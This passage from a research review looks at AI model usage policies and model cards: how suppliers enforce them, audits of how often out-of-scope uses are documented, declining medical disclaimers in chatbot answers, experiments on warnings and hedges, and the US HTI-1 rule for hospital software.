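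One practical reason for this rule is that a product may combine dozens of components, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, the product's developers would have to obey them all. This problem already arises when developers merge two AI models into one, because nobody is sure how to combine the models' policies. Klyman adds that a cautious legal department may tell a company to choose a model without restrictions, so a supplier that adds restrictions could lose users.

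Chae and colleagues reply that clear rules would reduce legal uncertainty for researchers, and that if developers don't regulate themselves, governments may impose stricter ones. The first point holds only if the rules really are clear. The second is a fair warning to the industry, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a licence is the wrong place for these rules.

A supplier can avoid much of the conflict by giving advice instead of imposing limits. It could release a model under Apache 2.0 and write in the model card that the model often gets drug doses wrong. The licence would still permit medical use, but a clinic that read the card would know why to avoid it. Advice would not stop a spammer, but a licence restriction probably wouldn't either. Advice would be less effective than a restriction mainly at companies where lawyers read the licence carefully but engineers don't read the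 model card.

### What is known about enforcement

Companies that host their own models enforce their policies. Anthropic monitors use and may warn a customer, slow down or limit access, or close the account. OpenAI has similar powers and lets users appeal. In August 2026 it reported banning a group of ChatGPT accounts from Russia (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The accounts promoted a supposed think tank in Israel, whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

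It is hard to find out how often developers enforce these policies, or against whom. In 2024, 10 of 14 developers disclosed some general information about enforcement, and eight disclosed whether users could appeal. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its policy for generative AI. Klyman contrasts these limited disclosures with the enforcement reports that social media companies regularly publish.

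Monitoring probably works better for the prohibitions than for the high-risk requirements. Anthropic can see a request for malware in the text it receives, but it usually can't see whether a doctor read a suggested diagnosis before the patient did, because that happens later, in the clinic. Anthropic could ask customers for records of their reviews, but a recruiter could mark hundreds of applications as reviewed without reading them. Closer monitoring would also mean inspecting more of what users type, which in a clinic includes patients' medical details.

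Suppliers of open-weight models have done much less. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in late 2024, no maker of an AI model, open or closed, had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its use terms. There had been good opportunities to do so. For example, people used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to make sexual images of real people without their consent, although its terms prohibited harassment. The San Francisco City Attorney, not a supplier, sued websites that misused open models in this way.

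Download sites can remove models, and Chae and colleagues want them to do so more often when a model is repeatedly misused. But Hugging Face and GitHub have struggled to enforce even their own policies across thousands of models. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires a supplier to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the model's hidden labels for AI-generated content. The licensee must then stop using the model, but the supplier can't delete the copy on the licensee's computer.

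## How much usage guidance published models carry, and why it is missing

Nearly every popular open-weight model now has a model card, but many cards have nothing about unsuitable uses. Estimates of the share of models with usage guidance range from 21% to 67%, depending on which models the researchers picked and what they counted as guidance.

### Recent audits

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card of some kind and 425 (85%) had an explicit licence. They also searched the cards for keywords based on NIST's list of risks from generative AI. They counted 376 models (75.2%) with safety-specific fields, but only 106 (21.2%) with an acceptable use policy.

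The 75.2% does not measure how many models carry usage guidance. The most common topic was information security (288 models), followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256) and harmful bias (183). A clinic could read a card that covers all of these and still not know whether the model is fit to summarise patients' notes.

The 21.2% figure would have nearly doubled, to about 40%, if Chae and colleagues had counted Alibaba's unlinked policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Leaving the policy out seems right, since few developers would come across it.

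The best recent figure for how many model cards cover out-of-scope uses comes from Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*. They rated 100 Hugging Face cards, for models of many types and sizes, on whether each of 11 topics was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Only about 60% of the cards mentioned out-of-scope uses at all, while more than 90% covered the model's architecture and test metrics. The share was almost the same among the long cards that Toma and colleagues studied, at 29 of 48.

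Guidance can also be hard to find within a card. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their 100 cards, and information about usage appeared under 97 of them. Some of those sections probably explain how to run the code rather than what the model is suitable for. Still, a personnel office comparing five models would have to read all five cards because it couldn't rely on searching for "intended use".

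Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, studied 66,909 Hugging Face models to find out what the popular ones have in common. They also examined 18 popular models' cards closely. Of these, 17 had sample code, and a keyword check found content about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. With so few cards, the true share of popular models with such content could be anywhere from about 44% to 84%. Two thirds is probably too high an estimate, because the 18 cards were unusually long, with a median of over 1,000 words against 451 for the most-downloaded tenth of models.

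### What has changed since 2022

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked 132 documents by hand. Fifty were cards for popular Hugging Face models, 52 were model cards from GitHub and from companies, and 30 were ordinary GitHub README files with no mention of model cards. Only 32% of the documents described situations in which people should not use the model, and only 35% discussed bias or ethics at all.

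Hugging Face had adopted model cards, written training material about them and displayed every model's README file under the label "Model Card", but its cards contained only about as much information as README files without the label. Cards from companies, and from GitHub developers who had chosen the format themselves, contained more.

A few model cards gave very good guidance. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in pictures, warned that it might fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in dark scenes. A shop that wanted to count visitors on a badly lit staircase could use that warning. Most developers were much vaguer about the inputs their models could handle. One card, for example, identified a model as Dutch without specifying whether it suited news, social media or product reviews.

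The largest analysis, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), covered 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Most models with substantial downloads had a card by then, but the cards varied a lot in how informative they were.

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) studied developers' documentation in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*. They started with 2,347 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face, removed those that didn't discuss ethics, kept one copy of each repeated text, and analysed the remaining 265. Restrictions on use were among the three largest themes. But most developers described risks only briefly, and the little advice they gave on reducing them was too vague to follow. Many projects shared identical ethics text, which is very unlikely to have described each model's own weaknesses.

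Almost all popular models now have a model card. The share that lists out-of-scope uses also seems to have risen, from about a third in Bhat's sample to 60% in Mamirov's, but the samples differ too much to show how much of this is real improvement. The complaint about vague wording hardly changed between 2023 and 2026.

### Why the figures differ

| Audit | Documents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
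| Bhat and colleagues | 132 documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies | A situation in which not to use the model | 32% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 varied Hugging Face cards | Out-of-scope uses, even if only mentioned | About 60% |
| Wu and colleagues | 18 popular Hugging Face cards | Content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded open-weight models | An acceptable use policy | 21% |

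Much of the spread comes from differences in the third column. A card that named an intended use but no limits would pass Wu's check and fail Bhat's. Chae's 21% counts formal policies, which a developer could easily omit even after writing a careful list of unsuitable uses.

Keyword searches also tend to overcount. Gao and colleagues read a sample of the documents their search had flagged and found that 36.2% of the Hugging Face cards and 61.3% of the GitHub README files had nothing to do with ethics. "Disclaimer" was one of the worst keywords, because many cards include a note that Hugging Face's staff, not the model's developers, wrote the card. The search had flagged 656 of 1,869 Hugging Face cards, or 35%. Without the false hits, the share would be about 22%. Gao and colleagues then dropped the two worst keywords. A similar error rate in the 2026 keyword counts would lower those counts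 considerably.

Human readers pose a different problem because they disagree. Bhat and colleagues found it too subjective to judge how well a document described a model's scope, so they instead asked 22 yes-or-no questions about whether the information was there. Raters still agreed only moderately in the second round of testing. The researchers clarified the three most disputed questions, which improved agreement on those, and one author rated all 132 documents.

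The audits' findings on popularity also seem to conflict. In Chae and colleagues' sample, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance keywords a card contained. Wu and colleagues found that cards for the most-downloaded 10% of their models had a median of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. Both findings can be true because Chae and colleagues compared very popular models with extremely popular ones, while Wu and colleagues covered a much wider range. Longer cards don't necessarily contain more usage guidance either, since popular models' cards also had more code samples and more links to papers and software.

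In Chae's data, the developer's identity was a better guide than download counts to how much safety documentation a model had. Cards from Meta and Google contained many more safety keywords than Qwen's did.

None of these audits used a random sample of all published models. Wu and colleagues began with about 2.67 million repositories and kept 2.5% of them, excluding most of the others because they were too new, too small or had fewer than two "likes". The typical model on Hugging Face may well have a much worse card than the audited models do, but it probably has hardly any users who could be misled.

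### What an audit cannot show

Checking that a model's documentation has an entry for out-of-scope uses does not show whether the entry is correct or whether a deployer could act on it. PeopleNet's limit of 10 by 10 pixels and a line such as "not for harmful purposes" would both pass this check.

Missing entries can also overstate the lack of guidance. Bhat and colleagues generally did not follow links, and 45 of their 132 documents referred readers to an academic paper without summarising it. Some of those papers may well contain the missing limits. An engineer with enough time might find them, but most recruiters never would.

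Only one of these studies, *What's documented in AI?*, offers evidence about readers. It added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. This suggests that some people look at the card when they choose a model, but it doesn't show that they read the part about unsuitable uses. An effective warning might also reduce downloads.

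### Companies' disclosures

Audits of Hugging Face leave out models that companies host only on their own platforms. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers, with both open and closed models, on 100 transparency items. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

This drop is weak evidence that usage guidance got worse. The researchers changed many of the items between the last two editions and scored some companies for the first time. Only a few of the 100 items concern usage guidance, such as whether a company discloses permitted and prohibited uses, gives developers documentation for responsible use, and explains how it enforces its policy. Other items include the water used in training and the company's organisation chart.

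IBM ranked first with a score of 95, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs. All three sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments can ask for documents before buying. xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The code may have caused this, or companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

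### Disclaimers in chatbot answers

A person who asks a chatbot about a rash will probably never see a model card, but the supplier could put a short warning in the answer itself. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested how often models included such a warning. In early 2025 they put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released from 2022 onwards. They also gave models that accept images 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin.

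For the medical questions, the average share of answers with a disclaimer fell steadily with the year of the model's release:

| Year of release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The averages combine models with very different rates. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from 2025, gave none. Rates also varied by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer can also be dangerous.

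Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't fit their own results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four image models from 2025, gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. A simple average over the four models would be about 10%, which is still a fall but a much smaller one.

They also used a strict definition, counting an answer only if it made clear that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count, although a patient with chest pain may find it more useful than a statement about the model's qualifications. The researchers reached every model through its API, the connection that software developers use, so they would have missed any standing notice on a chatbot's own screen. Suppliers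 have since released several newer generations of models, so the 0.97% figure may be out of date.

More accurate image models tended to give fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why the disclaimers disappeared. Suppliers may have decided that better models need fewer warnings, or newer models may have become more accurate and less cautious for unrelated reasons. The researchers want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting the disclaimer is the more valuable part of the proposal, since most people would soon stop reading the same sentence at the top of every reply.

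### Why developers leave guidance out

To learn why developers write so little, Tang, Li and colleagues (*Navigating Uncertainties*, 2026) interviewed 17 people who had documented generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub. Most had adapted existing models rather than built new ones.

Many developers did not know what to write. One had found it easy to state the proper use of an earlier model he worked on, which detected empathy in text. But a language model had too many possible uses, and anyone could download it, so he considered any list of misuses "a speculative guess". He tried to think of some with colleagues, then asked his company's legal consultants, who knew of misuses that had not occurred to him.

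Other developers did not know how to measure what they wanted to report. One tested his model for bias with a well-known benchmark, partly because it was easy to run, but did not test for false statements because he rarely saw other companies do so. Another, who built storytelling models, had no good benchmark for stories and saw no point in reporting maths scores, so he published no standard results. These choices are understandable, but they mean a card's contents may depend more on which tests are convenient than on which failures would hurt somebody.

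Expert help made a visible difference to the warnings. One developer's employer had an ethics team, which offered to help with the model card's section on bias, risks and limitations and tried to provoke the model into producing offensive content. The developers wrote every other section themselves. Among the documents Tang and colleagues collected, a card produced with organisational support included a warning that the model would give a medical diagnosis if asked, which a clinic would need to know. An academic developer without such a team could write only that models of this kind tend to make things up.

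Some developers had reasons not to publish guidance even when they knew what to write. One asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. Another, at a start-up that sells small, efficient models, thought it was technically possible to measure bias and false statements, but the company was putting efficiency first. The same developer did much more testing for paying customers, who wanted proof that a model worked for their own purposes. This fits the high transparency scores of companies that sell to businesses.

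Fear of liability had a similar effect. Some participants worried that if they described appropriate uses, people might hold them accountable for inappropriate ones. One team pasted the same disclaimer into every card to tell users it accepted no liability. The fear has some basis, but a disclaimer repeated on every card doesn't tell users what a particular model is suited for.

Developers also left the job to others. Someone who adapts a model may assume that its original makers have tested it for bias, or that whoever deploys it will. One participant saw no need to report bias because the training data were public and others were probably checking them. Another participant's model card told users to retest the model in their own application, which few small deployers can do.

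Finally, few people seemed to care about the documentation. Two developers whose teams had put effort into documenting ethical issues got little or no response to those sections. A third said that users skipped his documentation and asked him questions on Discord, a chat platform. Any usage guidance a developer gives there reaches only the people in the conversation.

Seventeen interviews can show that these reasons exist, but not how common each one is. All the participants worked in the US or the EU. They had also volunteered to talk about documentation, so they probably care about it more than most, and developers who write no documentation may have simpler reasons.

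Mamirov and colleagues add some mostly organisational explanations. Good documentation is expensive, it can reveal trade secrets, and the necessary knowledge is often split between engineers, safety staff and the communications department. Several competing templates exist, and hardly anyone checks the finished documentation. These are arguments rather than measurements, but the interviews support the first two. Usage guidance can get little weight even in the researchers' own scoring scheme, which awards 3 points out of 100 for out-of-scope uses and 4 for describing the architecture.

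Small developers have the least time to write usage guidance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, point out that most models now come from people without a large company's resources. They had language models draft documentation for 2,541 models and datasets, using the research paper, code repository and Hugging Face page for each. The drafts agreed closely about ethics, mainly because the sources contained so little on the subject.

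### Would a reminder help?

Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that prompts developers while they work. It adds a panel beside the code in JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write and run their models. The panel lists the standard sections of a model card, with a short explanation and links to good examples. DocML flags any empty sections when someone tries to export a card. It also links sections to the code they describe.

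In a test with sixteen data scientists, eight used DocML and eight worked without it. All had learned about the model card proposal beforehand. Each received an unfinished project with a poor model card. They chose between two models and improved the documentation, then built a new model and updated the card, with about 20 minutes for each task.

Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, while nobody in the other group did. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the tool made no difference and three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, all three would end up in the same group about one time in five. Also, because of a technical fault, one of the three got access to the tool only at the end of the second task.

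DocML did not make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three inconsistencies between the card and the code, and the group using DocML fixed nine in total, compared with ten in the group without it. Only one participant was reported to have edited the section on intended use, and that participant was in the group without the tool.

Perhaps the most striking result is that none of the eight data scientists wrote anything about ethics when they had only 20 minutes and no prompt, even though they had just heard about model cards and knew that researchers were watching. Real deadlines are longer but come with more distractions.

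Wu and colleagues suggest that sites such as Hugging Face could run a similar check and flag cards with no section on limitations or intended use. This would take little work and reach far more developers than an add-on that each of them has to install. It would help most where a developer knows that a model fails on dark photographs but never thought to mention it. It would do much less for a developer who has run no tests or is afraid of being sued, and the team with the standard disclaimer would probably paste that disclaimer into the missing section.

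## Whether guidance changes what people do

DocML, the tool that prompts data scientists to fill in a model card, was tested on people who write guidance. Most experiments on people who receive guidance test something much shorter than a model card, such as a one-line warning next to a chatbot's answer. These experiments show that a warning can change decisions, but a general one often has little effect.

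Guidance can make people rely on a tool less where it is wrong, which is the aim. It can also have the unwanted effect of making them rely on it less where it is right, or it can change nothing. A study that reports only lower trust doesn't show whether people relied on the tool less where it was wrong or where it was right.

### General warnings

Many chatbot answers still contain some kind of caution. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. Only 11% included a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, but 85% recommended seeing a professional. Sharma and colleagues would not have counted that recommendation as a disclaimer. It appeared in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers and 66% of answers to clinicians.

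The most familiar warning is probably "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Kıyak and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial with medical students, who used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of such experiments, reports that students who saw the warning took the chatbot's advice about as readily as those who didn't.

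A different disclaimer did better in an experiment reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). Four hundred American crowdworkers each answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers deliberately mixed good and bad advice. For about a quarter of the participants, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.

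On the logic questions, people who saw this reminder rejected wrong advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those who didn't. They also accepted correct advice slightly more often (71% against 66%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. These percentages exclude cases where the participant had already chosen the same answer as the chatbot.

The results for the bean task were less encouraging. If relying on the chatbot means adopting its number almost completely, the reminder raised the rejection of bad advice from 68% to 79%. It also seemed to lower the use of good advice, from 47% to 39%, though this change was not statistically significant. Bo and colleagues found no overall improvement in how well people told good advice from bad, and the reminder did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's final answers in either task.

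It isn't clear why the reminder worked on the logic questions when ChatGPT's notice failed with the medical students. The reminder may have worked because it gave an instruction, while the notice only stated a fact that most of the students already knew. The crowdworkers had also worked out their own answer first, which may have made them more critical. Half of the crowdworkers finished the experiment in under ten minutes, so it can't show whether anyone would still notice the reminder after a month. Bo and colleagues expect that users may learn to ignore it.

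Warnings can also change people's opinion of AI without protecting them from a particular falsehood. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues also review, a message discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific AI-generated misinformation they read.

### What people say and what they do

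Researchers often ask people how a warning affected them, because that is easier than observing what they do. The answers can be very unreliable.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice about money, health and AI, with a disclaimer in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top, or with no disclaimer. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5. The bold version scored highest, at 3.40, but people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12. The differences between the versions were not statistically significant. One participant said that the disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI by making it seem aware of its limits, but one remark in such a small study is very little evidence for this effect.

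Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering questions about travel and sleep. Half saw versions with source labels and a note saying that the answer might be incomplete and should be checked. That half reported a stronger intention to verify the answer (4.72 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale), but almost the same intention to rely on it.

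Yu and colleagues also recorded whether people opened an optional panel of source information. In the group with the note, 42% did so, compared with 27% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the difference was still compatible with no effect. The source labels, such as "authoritative source A", did not refer to real sources, so the experiment also couldn't test whether people would have found a mistake by checking.

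### Doubt expressed in the answer itself

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 American crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. They could also use any other source.

The participants were in four groups. One saw AI answers without hedges. In two others, half the answers began with a hedge, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). The fourth group had no AI.

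First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance. People without the AI did slightly better than any other group, with 74.2% correct.

Kim and colleagues then separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. This analysis was exploratory, so the exact figures are uncertain.

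| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 64.7% | 77.9% |
| Plain answers only | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 43.6% | 92.2% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 52.0% | 89.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 32.8% | 94.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 48.0% | 83.1% |

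Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If *w* is the share of wrong answers, the average change in accuracy is:

8.4 × *w* − 3.0 × (1 − *w*)

In the experiment, the AI was wrong half the time, and hedging raised accuracy by 2.7 points. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time, the same hedge on every answer would lower accuracy by 1.9 points. The gain when the AI is wrong and the loss when it is right cancel out at an error rate of about 26%. For the impersonal hedge, which lowered accuracy more when the AI was right, they cancel out at about 43%.

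These calculations assume that people would react the same way to a better AI and that all mistakes matter equally. In medicine, wrongly trusting an answer may do far more harm than wrongly doubting one, so a clinic could reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to avoid misplaced trust. But the calculations show why a warning that suited an unreliable chatbot can be unhelpful on a better one.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges regardless of whether the AI was right. A system that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong could gain most of the benefit with much smaller drawbacks. But it would need a good estimate of its own reliability, and language models have often been overconfident.

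Stronger wording has larger effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on a model's answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up. They relied on it 0% to 8% of the time with most versions of "I'm not sure", and 84% to 96% of the time with most versions of "I'm sure" or "I'm certain". All the published percentages are multiples of four, so each phrase may have been tested only about 25 times, but the gap is very large. A supplier could therefore stop almost everyone from relying on a chatbot by making it sound very unsure, but people would then ignore its correct answers too.

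Labels can have a similar drawback. In Lin and Zhang's experiment with 433 people, readers found correct information in a text about science less credible when they were told that AI had written it. Readers learn from such a label where a text came from but not how to use it, so they have no good way to decide which parts to doubt.

Making an answer easier to check may work better than making it sound doubtful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested several features of chatbot answers in a large controlled experiment. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Microsoft warns designers that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with a product's actual users.

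### Documents that people read in advance

A usage statement also depends on people reading it before they need it and then remembering it. Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), written by the British civil servants behind an AI assistant for government, compares disclaimers and terms of use to "may contain nuts" labels and describes them as unlikely to work alone, partly because few people read them.

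People may also overstate how much they read. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants with access to the AI said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on their own reading of the sources it linked to, but they had clicked a link for only about a third of the questions. Some may have thought reading the titles was enough. If people often don't open links directly beneath an answer, they are unlikely to search a supplier's website for a model card.

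In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) made sure that people saw the information. They showed 418 British adults an AI system that assesses photographs of skin lesions for signs of melanoma. Everyone received an introduction, which varied by group. One group saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's result. Other groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples. Participants then rated their trust in 15 predictions.

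Ventura and colleagues measured the gap between each person's trust in the AI and its actual performance. The set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in this gap on average, and the introduction explained only about 3% more. The researchers conclude that experience of individual cases matters more than information given in advance.

That comparison probably exaggerates the importance of experience, because the AI performed better on some sets of cases than on others. Even if every participant had given the same trust rating throughout, the gap would have varied between sets, and the cases would have seemed to explain that variation. For the trust ratings themselves, the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction explained nearly as much, a further 5.4%. Trust also did not become more accurate as participants gained experience over the 15 cases.

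The experiment measured trust, not use. The stated limit was also hard to apply, because a person looking at one photograph can't easily tell whether a small rotation would have changed the result. Guidance seems to work better when it helps people recognise when a tool fails. Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of where an AI tended to make mistakes in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues report that these descriptions helped people detect errors and make better decisions about when to rely on the AI.

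This is the best experimental support for specific lines in a usage statement, such as the CV company's warning about two-column CVs. A general line about inaccurate output is closer to the notice that failed with medical students. But Cabrera's participants received the descriptions as part of an experiment, while a recruiter would have to find the statement among many other documents and remember it when it applied.

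There is less evidence on complete documents, and most of it is opinion. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) starts from the problem that standard model cards mainly suit machine learning experts. Researchers interviewed 30 people while they used either standard cards or versions that let them try out the model. The study produced design advice but did not measure whether anyone used a model differently. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) tested a short card about the risks and benefits of an AI system. Some people found it too simple, including a compliance expert who wanted more guidance on complex aspects.

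Even a document that people read and follow can mislead them if it reports the wrong test. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the models did so in less than 34.5%, which was no better than people using their usual resources. A usage statement for a health chatbot for the public should therefore report how well people do with it, because the 94.9% alone would make the chatbot look suitable for a use in which it gave no benefit.

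### Blocks and obstacles

A supplier can also build a restriction into the product, for example by blocking it from ranking Polish CVs. None of the experiments above tested such a block, but Kim and colleagues' group without AI gives a rough idea of what a complete block would do.

When the AI was wrong, 64.7% of answers from the group without it were correct, compared with 33.0% in the group that saw plain answers. No warning in the experiment improved accuracy nearly as much. But when the AI was right, the group without it was correct less often, by 10.6 percentage points. On these figures, blocking the AI would improve accuracy only if it was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. Blocking therefore makes sense for uses where the supplier knows the tool usually fails, but much less sense for uses the supplier just hasn't tested.

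Some designs leave the tool available but make its advice take more effort to follow. In one version of Bo and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot explained its reasoning but left out the final answer. On the bean question, where any movement towards the chatbot's estimate counted as reliance, this raised the rejection of bad advice from 15% to 43% but cut the use of good advice from 91% to 67%. People also spent much longer on the advice. Other researchers have reduced excessive reliance by making people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. That might be practical for a recruiter choosing between five finalists, but not for one with six hundred applications.

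The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Example for the CV model | Where the tool is wrong | Where the tool is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document read once | A 200-word statement sent with the contract | Specific descriptions of failures helped in experiments; the effect in ordinary use is unknown | Unknown in ordinary use |
| Warning at the moment of use | "Check the dates by hand" beside each two-column CV | People relied on it less in some experiments and no less in others | From no clear loss to a fall of about 12 points in accuracy |
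| Block | The software won't rank CVs in Polish | Probably the largest effect, if the supplier can detect the use | The user loses all the benefit |

No experiment has compared all three with the same people and task, so the differences between the rows may partly reflect differences between the studies. A supplier can also use more than one. It could block Polish CVs, which software can easily recognise, put a warning beside two-column CVs, and leave the advice about former soldiers in the document.

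Blocking a use can push it to another product, and a laboratory can easily miss this. If the CV software blocks the ranking of nurses, a busy recruiter may paste the nurses' CVs into a general chatbot instead. The supplier's records would then show that the out-of-scope use had stopped, although it had moved to a product that might be worse at the job.

### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned deployers to receive a usage statement or not, then counted the out-of-scope uses in each group. The participants in the experiments above were mostly crowdworkers, students and members of the public, and they used the AI for tasks the researchers chose. Blanchard and colleagues note that even field studies of how people respond to false answers from an organisation's chatbot are rare.

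In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants some tasks that suited the AI and others beyond its abilities, and trained some of the consultants to write better instructions for it. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from this work that even experts may struggle to tell where an AI will perform poorly. But the experiment can't show whether a usage statement would have stopped consultants from choosing unsuitable tasks for the AI, because it tested training rather than a statement and the consultants didn't choose their tasks.

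The CV company could run the missing trial with its own customers. It should randomly assign whole organisations to groups, because recruiters in the same office share documents. The first group would get the usual manual. The second would get the manual and the 200-word usage statement. The third would get both, and would also see the relevant line of the statement whenever someone was about to break it, for example by rejecting an unread CV.

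Over six months, the software could record most of the relevant data, including the language of each CV, the type of job, and whether anyone opened a CV before rejecting the applicant. The main result would be the share of customers with at least one out-of-scope use. The company should also count ordinary uses, to check that the statement doesn't discourage customers from ranking office workers. Because an out-of-scope use isn't always harmful, experienced recruiters should reread a random sample of the rejected CVs without seeing the scores.

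Suppose 30% of customers with the usual manual use the model out of scope. With the conventional standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), a supplier would need about 120 customers in each group to detect a fall to 15%, and about 290 to detect a fall to 20%. Only a large supplier has that many customers.

If the statement failed, the company would want to know which of the four conditions for effective guidance was missing. It would know that it had written the statement, and its records could show who had opened it and what they did next. A short quiz could test whether they understood it, but it would have to wait until the six months were over because it would also remind people of the rules.

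Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring doubt, checking and reliance separately, and recording whether a check succeeded. For a recruiter, that means finding out whether she doubted a score, opened the CV, noticed that the model had misread the dates, and changed her decision. The researchers should also ask customers whether they have moved any work to another tool.

The trial can include a group that receives no statement only for a limited time, because Colorado's law will require suppliers to give one from January 2027 and the EU's rules for CV software apply from December 2027. A supplier could send its new instructions to a randomly chosen half of its European customers six months before the EU deadline, and to the rest at the deadline. After that, it could still compare a long manual that meets the legal requirements with the same manual plus a one-page summary.

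The records would cost little to collect, but a supplier may not want to publish proof that its customers ignore its instructions. A regulator or a large buyer, such as a national health service, might have to ask for the trial.

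## The US rule on usage information in hospital software

Since January 2025, companies that sell certified patient-record software to US hospitals have had to tell users what its predictive tools are for and where not to use them. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026, partly because the government found no evidence that anyone had read the information.

### What the software had to show

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for health-record software. Companies join voluntarily, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some programmes of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. According to *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mintz, more than 96% of hospitals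 and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products. A condition of certification therefore affects almost every US hospital.

In January 2024, ONC (2024) published a rule, usually called HTI-1, with new conditions for software that helps staff make decisions about patients. From January 2025, any predictive tool that a company supplied with its certified software had to come with 31 "source attributes", which are plain-language pieces of information about the tool. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post, and *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health-technology association HIMSS, describe the main kinds. The right-hand column below shows what a company might write about an imaginary score that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital.

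| Kind of attribute | Example |
|---|---|
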